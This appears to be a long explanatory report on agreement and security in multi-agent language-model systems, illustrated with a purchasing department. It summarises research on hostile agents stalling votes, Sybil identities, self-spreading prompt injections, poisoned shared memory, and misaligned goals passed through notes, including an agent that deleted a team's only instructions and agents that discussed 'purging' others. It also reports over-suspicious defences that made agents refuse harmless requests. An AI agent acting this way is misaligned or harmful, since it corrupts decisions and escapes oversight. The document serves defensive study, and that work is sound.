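Pease, Shostak and Lamport (1980), in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, worked out how many such liars a group can tolerate. They had computers in mind that must agree on something like the time or a sensor reading. Each computer has a value of its own and exchanges messages with each of the others. At the end, all sound computers must have the same list of everyone's values, and the list must show the true value of every sound computer. The entry for a faulty computer can be anything, as long as it is the same on every sound computer's list. If B of the N members are Byzantine and messages are unsigned, a procedure that guarantees this exists only if

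N ≥ 3B + 1

A group therefore needs four members to tolerate one traitor, seven to tolerate two and ten to tolerate three, so the department's three assessors can't tolerate any.

To see why, suppose assessor 1 votes for Alder and assessor 2 for Birch. Assessor 3 is hostile and tells each of them that it agrees. Assessor 2 then tells assessor 1 that it heard "Birch" from assessor 3. Assessor 1 can't tell whether assessor 3 gave two different answers or assessor 2 is lying. If assessor 2 is lying, then assessor 3 is sound and assessor 1 must record the vote it received, which was Alder. Since both cases look the same to assessor 1, it has to record Alder in both. By the same reasoning, assessor 2 has to record Birch. Each now counts two votes to one for its own favourite. Pease and colleagues proved that no number of further message rounds can solve this.

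*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) shows that generals who need to agree only approximately, such as by attacking within ten minutes of one another, face the same limit as generals who must agree exactly.

Adding a fourth assessor solves the problem. All four send out their votes, then pass on the votes they received. Each of the three sound assessors has three reports of the hostile one's vote, one received directly and two through colleagues. Because the sound assessors truthfully pass on what they heard, they all have the same three reports. They record the majority, or a default fixed in advance if all three reports differ. If the hostile assessor lies about a sound colleague's vote, the other two sound assessors still receive the true vote twice. With B hostile assessors, the procedure needs B + 1 rounds of messages.

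Digital signatures make the task easier. Assessor 2 could show assessor 1 the vote for Birch signed by assessor 3, and both would know that assessor 3 had voted twice. Pease and colleagues showed that sound members can then agree on the list no matter how many others are faulty. If they decide by majority, the sound members still have to outnumber the faulty ones, so three assessors would be enough to tolerate one traitor. Signing software is cheap and widely available. But a hijacked assessor signs with its genuine key, so although a signature proves who cast a vote, it can't show whether that voter is sound.

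These procedures guarantee that sound members agree, but they may agree on a wrong answer. If a hostile assessor has already persuaded the other assessors of something false, the procedure will still count their mistaken votes.

The theorem also covers only whether a suitable algorithm exists. For the algorithm to work, sound members must carry out every step correctly, and language models may not. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) concludes that the classical guarantees don't apply to such agents, partly because their output varies from one run to the next. That conclusion probably goes too far. The algorithm works however a member arrived at its vote, so a language model can choose its vote and leave the relaying and counting to an ordinary program. Language models may even help to write that program, and *The End of Consensus Research?*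 (2026) describes coding agents that search for new agreement protocols.

### Groups that talk until they agree

The alternative is to let the agents talk until they seem to agree. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) tested this with a game. Each agent received a random number from 0 to 50, and the group had to settle on one number. No agent had any reason to prefer one number to another. In every round, each agent proposed a number to all the others with a short justification, then voted to stop or continue. The game ended when two thirds of the agents voted to stop, or after 50 rounds. The agreement was valid if all sound agents held the same number and at least one of them had started with it.

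Even with no hostile agent, only 41.6 percent of 600 runs ended in valid agreement. Qwen3-14B, the larger of the two models, succeeded in 67.4 percent of its runs and Qwen3-8B in 15.8 percent. Success fell with group size, from 46.6 percent with four agents to 33.3 percent with sixteen. When no agent is hostile, a program could solve the task every time by having each agent adopt the lowest number in the first round.

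Some groups received a warning that hostile agents might be present, although there were none. Qwen3-14B reached valid agreement in 59.1 percent of runs with the warning and 75.4 percent without it. The instructions without the warning assured the agents that everyone was honest and told them to "trust them!", although Berdoz and colleagues describe those instructions as not mentioning hostile agents. The 16-point gap is therefore the difference between a warning and explicit reassurance, and neutral instructions might give a result in between. The warning may have made agreement harder because it cast doubt on the other agents, whereas the sentence that helped in the debates run by Becker and colleagues cast doubt on a piece of information.

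Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four hostile agents to eight sound ones running on Qwen3-14B. They report that the success rate collapsed with just one hostile agent. Groups with up to three hostile agents were still within the classical limit, and the hostile agents were weaker than that limit allows for because they had to send the same message to everyone. Most failed runs ended after 50 rounds without agreement, and the sound agents rarely settled on an invalid result.

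The rules of the game help to explain why stalling was so common. Hostile agents also had a vote on whether to stop. When the group had three or four of them and none voted to stop, the game could end early only if all eight sound agents voted to stop in the same round. The hostile agents had instructions to prevent agreement, and they won if time ran out. They had no instructions to steer the group towards a particular number, so the experiment provides little evidence about an attacker who wants a particular supplier to win.

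*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* examined failed runs and found that agents agreed too early more often than they failed to settle on an answer. In 1,913 of these runs, the agents converged without checking whether the answer was right. In 834, the group kept switching between answers or stayed split. Which problem a company should expect more often probably depends on the task and on how easily one member can block a decision.

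### Why stalling is a harm of its own

Computer scientists distinguish between safety, which here means that a group never makes an invalid decision, and liveness, which means that it eventually makes a decision. A group that never decides anything is therefore safe. A company that counts only wrong decisions would find no fault with a purchasing department that never agrees on what to buy, even if staff lack the furniture they need.

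Someone may also profit from the delay. If the company keeps buying from its current supplier until the assessors choose a new one, that supplier could keep its business by hijacking just one assessor and making it object to every proposal. The attack would be hard to recognise, because an assessor that keeps asking for one more check looks careful.

Stalled discussions also use a lot of computing power. In the game run by Berdoz and colleagues, each agent called its model twice per round, so a group of twelve could make 1,200 calls without settling on a number. The bigger danger may be that people skip the vote to end the delay. For example, a manager tired of waiting might tell the payer to go ahead, which removes the protection the vote was supposed to provide.

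Still, a stall is easier to notice than a wrong decision, and may be preferable when the decision is about buying office chairs. The classical algorithms avoid stalls by running for a fixed number of rounds and using a default. If a traitorous commander sends no order, the loyal generals retreat. The department could similarly send a case to a manager after five rounds without agreement. The default should not be an outcome an attacker would want. If it is to renew the old contract, the current supplier still gains by stalling.

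### Discarding the extremes

In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, Anand and Pappas (2026) set a similar task for 15 sound agents, all running on a 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2. They added hostile agents, some pushing towards low numbers and others towards high ones. The classical limit allows up to seven hostile agents in a group with 15 sound ones. But with six, the sound agents did not agree in any of the 30 trials, whether they had 10, 20 or 30 rounds. A simple filter can make agreement much more likely.

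Anand and Pappas then had software remove the B highest and B lowest proposals before each sound agent saw them. Agreement rose to about 100 percent.

Suppose seven members of the department have to agree on a maximum price per chair, and two of them are hostile. The five sound members propose €98, €101, €103, €104 and €106. The hostile pair sends high numbers to one sound member and low numbers to another. Each recipient discards the two highest and two lowest values, then averages the rest:

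| | First recipient | Second recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile proposals | €180, €190 | €10, €20 |
| Average of all seven values | €126.00 | €77.43 |
| Values left after discarding | €103, €104, €106 | €98, €101, €103 |
| Average of the values left | €104.33 | €100.67 |

With the filter, the two members end the round less than €4 apart, and further rounds bring them closer together. Without it, they would be almost €49 apart, and both would be outside the range of the sound proposals. A hostile value can pass the filter only if one sound value is at least as high and another is at least as low, so it can never move the result outside the sound members' range.

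In the experiment, the agents saw the remaining proposals and chose their next number themselves, so the filter didn't need a formula for the final step. The number of values it discarded also didn't have to match the number of hostile agents. When it discarded six values from each end, the groups agreed in every trial with zero, two or four hostile agents. Without the filter, they agreed in 60, 30 and 20 percent of trials, respectively. The filter probably helps even when no agent is hostile because it leaves all the agents with nearly the same few central values. A small group can't discard as many extra values, since removing four from each end would leave a group of seven with none.

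The evidence for the filter is limited. The main results come from 30 trials per setting and the additional tests from 10, and ten successes in ten trials are compatible with a true success rate of about 72 percent. The model was also very small. The filter added little in a second network, where agents could reach only some of the others, because unfiltered groups there already mostly agreed up to the network's theoretical limit.

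The opponents were also easy to filter out because they didn't know about the filter and pushed towards the extremes, which it removes. This also explains why the filter kept working beyond the classical limit. Past that limit, for any procedure there is some attacker that can defeat it, but other attackers may still fail. Anand and Pappas acknowledge that a cleverer opponent could get past the filter by proposing numbers within the sound agents' range.

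The method also requires values that can be ranked, and suppliers have no natural order. The department could solve this by having each assessor score every supplier from 0 to 100, then discarding the extreme scores. Lee and colleagues adapted the idea to written answers by letting agents discard the ones they scored lowest, so their version works only as well as the agents can judge answers.

### Six malicious members out of seven

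*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) seems to contradict this. It reports that groups of seven language-model agents still performed well with six malicious members, far beyond the classical limit of two.

In Zheng and colleagues' first experiments, however, the six malicious agents weren't trying to deceive anyone. They had the same helpful instructions as the one sound agent, but they ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker model than the sound agent's GPT-4o mini. Each subject had ten questions, chosen because strong models tend to get them right and weak models often don't. On school maths, 63 to 71 percent of all first answers were right. The sound agent gave only 14 percent of those answers, so most of the malicious agents' first answers must have been right too. When all the agents could talk to each other, the group ended up right on nine of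 the ten questions.

Those groups also had a different task. An agent can check a maths solution for itself, so a correct answer has an advantage however many members support it. In the number game, no number was better than any other, and agents had only one another's proposals to guide them. A group can therefore do well on a question it can check despite having many weak members, and still fail to agree on an arbitrary choice when one member is hostile. The department's members can check whether an invoice adds up, but they may have little basis for choosing between two equally good suppliers.

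The groups did worse on a second set of questions that sounded dangerous but were harmless, such as how to kill someone in a video game. The right response was to answer normally, but no more than about a third of the first responses did so. Fully connected groups ended up right on eight of the ten questions, while groups connected in a star with a malicious agent at the centre ended up right on only one.

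In a later experiment, all six malicious agents did start with wrong answers, and the group still reached the right answer to every question. Zheng and colleagues had trained a small classifier to estimate from a model's internal activity whether its answer was correct. Agents then adopted their neighbours' answers when the classifier rated those answers more likely to be correct. The classifier served the same purpose as the outside judge in the credibility system. *Persuasion from Within* (2026) objects that this method requires access to the internal activity of every agent, including the hostile ones.

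In another version of the method, each agent states how confident it is. Agents adopt answers from more confident neighbours, so a liar can exploit the method by overstating its confidence. Lee and colleagues tested this version with their adversarial agents, which always claimed complete confidence. Four agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol solved every competition problem on their own, but only 10 percent after exchanging answers with three such liars. In a test with much smaller models, one liar in a fully connected group of seven reduced the strong agents' accuracy from 78 percent to zero.

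When each agent instead scored the messages it received and ignored what the senders claimed, the GPT-5.6 Sol agents still solved 93 percent of the problems. In the test with much smaller models, the strong agents fell from 74 to 67 percent. Three liars out of seven exceed the classical limit, and one is well within it. So for questions with a checkable answer, how agents weigh messages can matter more than the number of liars.

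### When the number of members can change

All of these results assume a fixed group. Pease and colleagues start from a known set of computers, of which at most B are faulty, and assume that the receiver of a message always knows who sent it. A company can meet these conditions for seven agents that it runs itself, but not if agents can start new agents that also get votes, or if outsiders can join.

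Suppose one of the seven members is bad and starts copies of itself. With one copy, the group has two bad members out of eight, which is still within the limit. With two copies, it has three out of nine, and agreement is no longer guaranteed because tolerating three bad members requires ten members in total. With six copies, the bad members have a majority.

In a Sybil attack, one participant poses as many. In their 2026 report, Reid and colleagues describe how an agent could register several times under different names and use those identities to create a false consensus or to vouch for itself in a rating system. Signatures don't prevent this, because each false identity can have its own key.

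*Deliberative Curation* (2026) describes a protocol for knowledge bases that many agents edit. The protocol gives new identities very little voting weight until others have approved their contributions. If an established member's vote counts as 1 and a newcomer's as 0.05, an attacker needs twenty newcomers to match one established member. But identities are very easy to create, and a thousand newcomers would have as much weight as fifty established members. The paper therefore also recommends other measures, such as limits on how fast an agent can act.

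A company can use a simpler rule for its own decisions. It can fix the list of voters before each vote, store it where no agent can change it, and let subagents influence the result only through the member that started them. The department's agents could then start as many subagents as they liked without gaining votes.

A fixed list controls the number of members, but not how many of them are bad. That number can rise during operation if a compromise spreads from one agent to another, as *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* notes. The classical algorithms don't have to identify the faulty members, so a department that went from two bad members to three might get no sign that it had passed the limit.

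## How far a bad message spreads, and what stops it

How soon a group has more bad members than it can tolerate depends on how easily one compromised agent can compromise others. This can happen through ordinary messages, when an agent reads something that changes its behaviour and then writes to its colleagues. In the purchasing department, the reader might read the hidden text in Alder's offer and write in its summary that Alder is the preferred supplier. The checker might then treat this as settled and repeat it to the assessors. Neither the checker nor the assessors have seen the offer, and each has handled a colleague's message as it normally would.

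If the sentence also ends up in shared memory, such as the supplier file, it can keep spreading after the company replaces the reader.

### The reproduction number

Epidemiologists measure how a disease spreads with the reproduction number R, the average number of others each infected individual infects. For a message between agents, R is the number of other agents a compromised agent reaches, multiplied by the share of them that adopt the message and pass it on.

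Suppose that in a company with a thousand agents, each compromised member reaches 8 others and 10 percent of them adopt the message. R is then 0.8. The first member convinces 0.8 others on average, those convince 0.64 more, and so on:

1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + … = 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5

An outbreak therefore averages five members, including the first, and ends by itself.

If 15 percent adopt the message, R is 1.2 and each generation is on average larger than the one before. Growth stops only because the message increasingly reaches agents that already have it. In a well-mixed network, where every agent is equally likely to contact any other, the share z that a large outbreak eventually reaches is given by

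z = 1 − e^(−Rz)

For R = 1.2, z is about 0.31, or about 310 of the thousand agents. But the message still dies out early about two times in three, because the first few agents may convince nobody. A company that has seen one or two such messages die out has therefore learned little about whether the next one will spread.

Raising adoption by five percentage points thus increases the outbreak from five agents to 310. This sensitivity also helps the defender, because a filter that stops just over a sixth of successful transmissions lowers R from 1.2 to below 1. A very convincing message is much harder to stop. If 90 percent of readers adopt it, R is 7.2. A filter that catches half of transmissions lowers R only to 3.6, and a large outbreak still reaches 97 percent of agents.

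### Why hubs and extra links help a message travel

The average number of contacts understates the danger when a few members have many more contacts than the rest. A message soon reaches one of these hubs, because so many connections lead to them, and the hub passes it on to many others.

The quantity K from percolation theory captures this effect, because a message that arrives over a random connection finds K − 1 onward connections on average. If each reader adopts it with probability p, then

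R = p(K − 1)

In a large random network with an average of four connections per member, K is 5, so a message can spread widely once p exceeds 25 percent. If 95 percent of the members instead have three connections and 5 percent have 23, the average is still four, but K rises to 8.75, and a message can spread widely once it convinces more than 13 percent of its readers.

The same K − 1 determines what share of its members a network can lose at random, so the hubs also raise that share from 75 to 87 percent. But an extra link that lets information get around a lost member also gives bad information another route. Designers can reduce this conflict by restricting what the extra link carries. A link that accepts only prices and dates in fixed fields can still replace a lost message and leaves little room for an instruction, though it could carry a wrong price.

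### The first demonstrations

*Agent Smith*, by Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), showed that messages could spread through groups of agents in this way. Its subtitle claims that a single image can jailbreak a million agents "exponentially fast", which means getting them to ignore their safety training. *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, by Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025), describes the environment of that demonstration as abstract and unrealistic.

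*Prompt Infection* (2024) tracked how a self-copying instruction spread from one infected agent through groups of 10 to 50 agents that talked freely. On average, it reached every agent by turn 4.7 in groups of 10 and by turn 6.3 in groups of 20. Doubling the group size added less than two turns, as expected with exponential growth. But the instruction spread this way only when it also raised its own importance score in the agents' memories. Agents recalled the memories they had rated most important, so without the inflated score, other memories outranked the instruction and it died out after three turns.

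*NetSafe*, also from 2024, compared network structures and, according to a review by Yang and colleagues, showed that structure affects how far an attack spreads. The review also covers CORBA, an attack that spreads blocking behaviour between agents. One hostile assessor that stalls a vote could then cause other assessors to stall too.

In some earlier demonstrations, the agents' memory stored exact copies of incoming text and images and supplied them again later. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) points out that the software copied the message in those cases, so the message never had to persuade an agent to pass it on. These results show a weakness in the memory's design, which developers can correct without making the model harder to persuade.

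### How an ordinary mistake becomes everyone's premise

A message can spread even if it contains no instruction to pass it on. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) traced a single false claim through six widely used frameworks for building teams of agents. In one test, they gave the agent that started the work an outdated notice about a data source that had moved. They counted another agent as adopting the claim if it repeated the claim as true or relied on it, but not if it mentioned the claim to reject it. In five of the six frameworks, every agent had adopted the claim by the end, including, in some teams, an agent whose job was to review or test the work.

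Xie and colleagues describe the process with three quantities. β is the probability that a message containing the claim makes its reader adopt it. δ is the probability that an agent drops the claim again in a given round. A is a table of who reads whose messages, and ρ(A), its largest eigenvalue, measures how strongly those connections reinforce one another. A claim held by only a few agents tends to grow if

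βρ(A) > δ

and the corresponding reproduction number is R = βρ(A)/δ. For seven agents that all read one another, ρ(A) is 6. For a star with messages in both directions it is about 2.4, and for a two-way chain about 1.8.

When the researchers fitted this model to their data, they got a δ between 0 and 0.025, so agents hardly ever gave up the claim once they had adopted it. With δ at 0.025, a claim spreads in all three arrangements even if it convinces only one reader in fifty per round. Xie and colleagues call R a heuristic and warn against using it as a calibrated prediction. R also fails for a strictly one-way chain, where ρ(A) is zero even though a wrong price can travel all the way from the reader to the payer.

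In the two frameworks built as stars, a claim that started with the orchestrator reached every agent. When the claim started with a worker, the infection rate was 9.7 percent in one framework and 15.9 percent in the other, because it could spread only if the orchestrator adopted it.

The researchers also tested false claims that arrived from outside in ordinary messages. A bare claim rarely affected the final result, although it did so 46.7 percent of the time in one combination of framework and task. When the same kind of claim looked like company policy or an urgent security notice, it corrupted 77 to 100 percent of results in five frameworks and 32 to 52 percent in the sixth, CrewAI. CrewAI and LangGraph both connect their agents in a star, but almost every such attack succeeded in LangGraph, so the way a framework handles messages can matter more than the shape of its network.

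Correcting a false claim later means redoing more work. When the researchers intervened at the second step, one round of work rested on the false claim. By the sixth step, almost four rounds did. In the purchasing department, a wrong delivery date is easy to fix while it is only in the reader's summary, but once the assessors have rejected two suppliers because of it, someone has to reopen the whole decision.

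### Evidence that spread is difficult

Papadopoulos and colleagues had much more trouble spreading ideas and goals. They had six agents work on a shared coding project and gave one a cause to promote, such as the welfare of whales or the supremacy of AI over humans. An automated search had refined the wording over many generations to make it as contagious as possible. An agent counted as infected only if, at the end, its own memory file clearly advocated the cause.

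Harmless causes spread among all the models tested, with the partial exception of one that often failed to write to its memory file. The cause of AI supremacy spread among agents running on DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Flash and a Qwen model, but not among those running on Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. Some infected agents discussed "purging" agents that had not joined. Truly harmful actions were rare, and an agent went as far as sending commands to the cloud service that hosted it in only one of 20 trials.

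The ideas also spread less when the first agent could reach only one colleague, which then had to convince the others. They usually got no further than that colleague.

In another experiment, agents met in pairs and lost their working memory after each meeting, so an idea survived only if the agent had written it into its files. Papadopoulos and colleagues state that a message spreads exponentially if each agent has more than 1/p meetings, where p is the chance of infection at each meeting. This is the same threshold as R = 1. Some messages passed through ten meetings, but their content often changed along the way. A text about the importance of American technology became one about the importance of the Linux operating system, and it went on spreading just as well. Such changes may make a message less harmful, but they also make it harder for a filter to recognise.

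A short warning about self-spreading ideas made agents almost immune to them. Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that the risk is real but currently limited, and they expect larger and more capable systems to strain these protections more.

The results probably differ from those of Xie and colleagues mostly because the messages were different. An agent that adopts AI supremacy has to give up its task, which a well-trained model has reasons to refuse. It has no such reason to reject a claim that a data source has moved, because it can believe the claim and keep working. In the purchasing department, a mundane falsehood about a bank account may therefore spread more easily than a call to rebel. The two experiments also used different models and tasks, so they don't settle the question.

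Liang and colleagues found further evidence that a team of agents can stop a bad message from spreading. They tested three multi-agent systems against two attacks that had succeeded in 37 to 77 percent of attempts on single agents. Neither attack caused any harmful actions. In one case, the agent that browsed the web read the malicious text, but the instruction never reached the agent that could delete files.

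This comparison makes the teams look somewhat safer than they are. Against single agents, an attack counted as a success if the agent clicked a malicious pop-up or gave a wrong answer. Against the teams, it had to cause something like the deletion of a file. The protection also disappeared when Liang and colleagues adapted their attack to the way each team passed on work, which produced the success rates of 40 to 78 percent described earlier. Dividing up the work seems to stop attackers who don't know how it is divided, but Liang and colleagues were able to work out each team's structure from its public replies.

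### Influence that no reader would notice

In the cases so far, someone who read the messages could have found the harmful part. In *Thought Virus* (2026), Weckbecker and colleagues studied how a disposition can spread between agents through associations no reader would notice. The study builds on subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a disposition from another model's text even though the text has no visible connection to it. As Papadopoulos and colleagues describe the study, an infected agent can shift the dispositions of the agents it talks to without either side noticing.

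If such influence turns out to be strong in working systems, it would defeat several usual protections. A filter that looks for harmful content would find none, and a warning about suspicious ideas would not help an agent that has read only a list of delivery dates. The remaining options would be to limit how much free text agents exchange and to judge agents by what they do.

*Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (2026) also studies spread that needs no identifiable bad message. Groups of three models played repeated games in which each player could cooperate or exploit the others, and over time the models drifted towards antisocial play. Reminding them of their original instructions often made the drift worse, whereas text that reinforced a model's existing traits reduced it. In the study by Papadopoulos and colleagues, by contrast, a brief warning succeeded.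 That warning described something the agent could recognise and refuse, but an agent whose partners gradually become less cooperative may never see a message that fits such a description.

### Messages that wait in memory

A message in shared memory can reach agents that never overlapped with its author. *When Successful Collaboration Becomes an Attack Surface* (2026) examines a system that stores a record each time a group solves a task, then shows the next group the three most similar records before the debate starts. A malicious member can leave a false "correction" in a record. The next group may trust the correction more because it comes from a successful task. In the purchasing department, a false statement about Birch in the file of a smoothly completed order would look more reliable than the same statement from an unknown source.

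An agent can also leave such a message without an outside attacker. Das, Tay and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents*, gave an agent a misaligned goal that it could not carry out, for example because it lacked permission to delete files. They then started a second agent that did not have the goal but had the permission and could read the first agent's notes. In one scenario, the second agent followed a note and deleted a team's only copy of its operating instructions.

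The researchers made the first agent misaligned on purpose. When the first agent's instructions stated the goal outright, the second agent carried it out in 58 percent of runs across 11 leading models. When they described only what the agent valued, the rate was 18 percent. Some goals survived 100 intervening sessions of unrelated work. In a subset of the tests, the rate was 71 percent without protection and 34 percent when another language model checked each note before it entered the memory. With the memory removed, the rate was still 11 percent, because agents wrote their notes into ordinary files instead. None of these rates measure how often agents become misaligned in the first place.

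A message stored in an assistant's memory can also spread outside the company. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) describes content that survives in one assistant's memory, gets into a new document and infects another person's assistant when the document is shared. An earlier demonstration used email assistants that stored incoming mail and used it to write replies. A company can clean its own files but has no access to a supplier's, so the message may come back with the supplier's next offer.

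### Isolation and message checks

The most direct way to lower R is to let fewer agents read each message. Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*, argue that one agent's message should be a limited contribution, not an unverified command to another. They think dividing memory and privileges between agents may be a more lasting defence than filtering text. The department could, for instance, give the checker only a supplier's name and registration number, and keep a separate memory for each purchase. A false entry about chairs would then never reach the people and agents who buy printers, but those agents would also never learn that Alder delivered the chairs three weeks late.

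A company can also cut off an agent that starts to behave oddly. In *Prompt Infection*, the infection reached all twenty agents within about six turns, so a manager who reads the logs in the evening would be far too late to stop it. Software would have to isolate the agent automatically, and every false alarm would stop somebody's work.

Message checks are meant to lower the adoption rate instead. Xie and colleagues' check splits each message into single claims and compares them with a record of confirmed claims. It lets confirmed claims through and sends contradicted ones back to the agent that wrote them, along with the evidence. If the record neither confirms nor contradicts a claim, the check either labels it or consults outside evidence, depending on the setting.

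| Protection | Results free of the false claim | Results both usable and free of it | Text used per good result (tokens) | Time per good result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent reviews its own message | 32% | 32% | 12,749 | 92 s |
| Doubtful claims only labelled | 89% | 88% | 21,227 | 150 s |
| Doubtful claims from hubs verified | 93% | 91% | 30,844 | 180 s |
| All doubtful claims verified | 94% | 93% | 57,610 | 218 s |

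Verifying every doubtful claim used almost twice as much text as verifying only those from hubs, and gained one or two percentage points. A claim spreads furthest when it comes from a hub such as the orchestrator, so a company with a limited budget should probably check the orchestrator's messages first.

Xie and colleagues also tried two existing defences that inspect whole messages or control which agent may act next. These kept the false claim out of 79 and 76 percent of results, but mostly by stopping the agents from producing usable work. Only 11 and 16 percent of results were both usable and free of the claim.

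Detecting false claims barely helped when the system could not act on them. With blocking and correction switched off, 3.1 percent of results stayed clean, compared with 2.2 percent with no protection, and the system used nearly five times as much text. The full method needs evidence that the agents cannot corrupt. In these tests, some of that evidence came from a knowledge base that the researchers had built themselves. To check a claim about a new supplier, the department would need a comparable source, such as the official company register.

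### The security tax

Making agents more suspicious also lowers the adoption rate, but they may then refuse legitimate requests. Peigné and colleagues measured this "security tax" in a simulated chemistry laboratory with seven agents. They sent one agent an instruction that would cause an explosion if the agent in charge of the robot received and obeyed it. Agents reworded the instruction as they passed it on.

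The researchers compared written safety instructions with "vaccines", which are false memories, placed in an agent's history, of having received a malicious message and handled it safely. The active version of each defence also had the agent try to stop the message from spreading, for example by warning other agents. In a separate test, they gave agents unusual but harmless requests and counted how many the agents accepted.

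| Defence | Simulations without an explosion | Harmless requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Passive instructions | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Active instructions | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| Passive vaccines | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| Active vaccines | 90.0% | 87.6% |

Only the written instructions reduced collaboration, although the paper's abstract says that the defences in general tend to. The vaccines did not measurably reduce it, and the active vaccines gave the best protection on average. With one version of GPT-4o, active instructions cut the acceptance of harmless requests from 92 to 17 percent. A purchasing agent set up this way might well refuse a manager's request to deliver to a temporary address.

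The averages combine models that behaved differently. GPT-4o mini blew up the laboratory in half of the simulations, with or without a passive vaccine, and GPT-3.5 did worse with written instructions than with no defence. Each combination of model and defence had only 36 simulations, and all the models are now old. Peigné and colleagues acknowledge that accepting odd requests is only a stand-in for working well together. An agent might accept every request and still waste other agents' time with warnings. A company that wants to use a vaccine or a warning would have to measure how it affects both security and cooperation among its own agents.

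### Removing what the message left behind

Stopping a bad message doesn't undo its effects, or as Yang and colleagues put it, "containment is not recovery". Suppose the department discovers on Friday that a hidden instruction hijacked the reader on Monday. It replaces the reader, and the message stops spreading. But the supplier file still lists Alder as the preferred supplier, the checker has written a report based on that entry, and Alder's new bank account is on the payer's list.

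To recover, the department first has to find everything that came from the bad entry. If each new entry in the file goes into two others the next day, one bad entry will have led to 62 others after five days. Searching for the original sentence won't find them all, because agents reword what they read. The department therefore has to start keeping provenance records before anything goes wrong, noting where each entry came from and which later entries relied on it.

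The next step is to revoke the permissions that the department granted because of the bad entry. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes BlockA2A, a system that supports this for agents from different companies and keeps audit logs that are hard to alter. Yang and colleagues caution that revocation may come too late for permissions and data that other agents have already passed on. If the coordinator started a subagent on Tuesday and gave it access to the supplier file, revoking the coordinator's access may not revoke the subagent's.

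Finally, the department has to repair the file. It can roll the whole file back to Sunday's version, which removes the bad entry but also a week of good work. Or it can delete only the descendants, though some of them will be correct. For example, the checker may have confirmed independently that Alder is solvent. Redoing those entries from the original documents is the safest and slowest option. Jing and colleagues note that shared memory and the connections between agents make rollback much harder than it is for a single agent, because the other agents have gone on working with what they read.

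An audit of 44 security evaluations by Yang and colleagues suggests why researchers have studied recovery so much less than spread. The most common measure, attack success rate, can be recorded as soon as the attack works, so an experiment can end just when recovery would begin. The set of agents was fixed in 42 of the evaluations, and the other two allowed only limited creation of new agents, so there were few descendants to find. Twenty evaluations recorded everything the agents did, but only one of those also recorded which events depended on which. Without that information, researchers can't check whether a clean-up has removed every trace of an attack.

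Recovery is also harder to define. An experimenter can see whether a file is gone, but to show that a system has recovered, they have to show that no entry, permission or agent still carries the attacker's influence. Restoring a backup doesn't guarantee recovery. Sunday's version of the supplier file is clean only if Monday's offer was the first to contain the instruction, and in the experiments by Das and colleagues, a note could wait through a hundred sessions before an agent acted on it. Restoring the department's files also won't bring back money that the payer has already sent.

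## Whether agents built on the same model fail together

The hidden instruction in Alder's offer had to pass from the reader to the checker and then to the assessors before it could mislead all of them. A flaw in a model doesn't have to spread between agents, because every agent that runs on the model already has it. The flaw is a common cause, meaning that it makes several agents fail without any of them influencing another, so isolating the agents or checking their messages won't prevent these failures.

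Such a flaw can lead the department's assessors to make the same mistakes, such as overrating suppliers with long client lists. They may also fall for the same attack, because a text that hijacks one also works on the others. Or they may pursue the same unintended goal, such as closing cases quickly whatever the result. Researchers have measured shared mistakes many times. They have less evidence on shared vulnerability to attacks, and the evidence on shared goals is mostly indirect.

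A system whose agents all run on one model or its close relatives is a monoculture. In their 2025 report, Reid and colleagues use "monoculture collapse" for what happens when agents built on similar models are vulnerable to the same inputs.

### Counting independent members

Suppose a company tests N agents on many questions and records a 1 for each wrong answer and a 0 for each right one. The correlation r between two agents' records is 0 if their errors are independent and 1 if they always fail on the same questions. If all agents err equally often and every pair has the same r, the share of agents that get a question wrong has a variance of

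s²(1 + (N − 1)r) / N

where s² is the variance of one agent's record. With independent errors it would be s²/N. The effective number of members is the number of independent agents that would give the same variance as the actual group:

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

In practice r differs from pair to pair, and researchers use the average. Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by N gives 1 / (r + (1 − r)/N). Adding members shrinks (1 − r)/N, but never below zero, so the effective number cannot exceed 1/r.

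| Average correlation r | 3 agents are worth | 10 agents are worth | 1,000 agents are worth | Ceiling (1/r) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | 1,000 | none |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 4.98 | 5 |
| 0.396 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.52 | 2.53 |
| 0.679 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.47 | 1.47 |

Correlation also makes a second approval less effective. The earlier calculation, in which two approvers that each miss 1 percent of bad orders together miss only 0.01 percent, assumed that their errors were independent. In general, two agents with error rate p are both wrong with probability p² + rp(1 − p), where r is the correlation between their errors. If r is 0.679, the two approvers together miss 0.68 percent of bad orders. The second approver then stops about a third of the bad orders that the first misses, instead of 99 percent.

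The average correlation can hide a group of members that fail together. Suppose three of five assessors are copies that always err together, and the other two are independent of them and of each other. Three of the ten pairs have a correlation of 1 and the rest have 0, so the average correlation, r, is 0.3 and the five seem to be worth 2.3 independent members. But the three copies decide every vote, so the group is right only as often as one copy. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) similarly warn in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* that when errors are concentrated in a small group of members, the measured correlation can fall while the majority becomes less reliable.

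The effective number also doesn't predict how often a vote will be right. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) explains that the right answer can win with less than half of the votes if the wrong answers are scattered. As more copies of one model vote, the result settles on the model's most frequent answer. If the reader's model misreads a certain price list as €10.50 six times out of ten, a hundred readers will almost certainly choose €10.50.

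### Copies of one model

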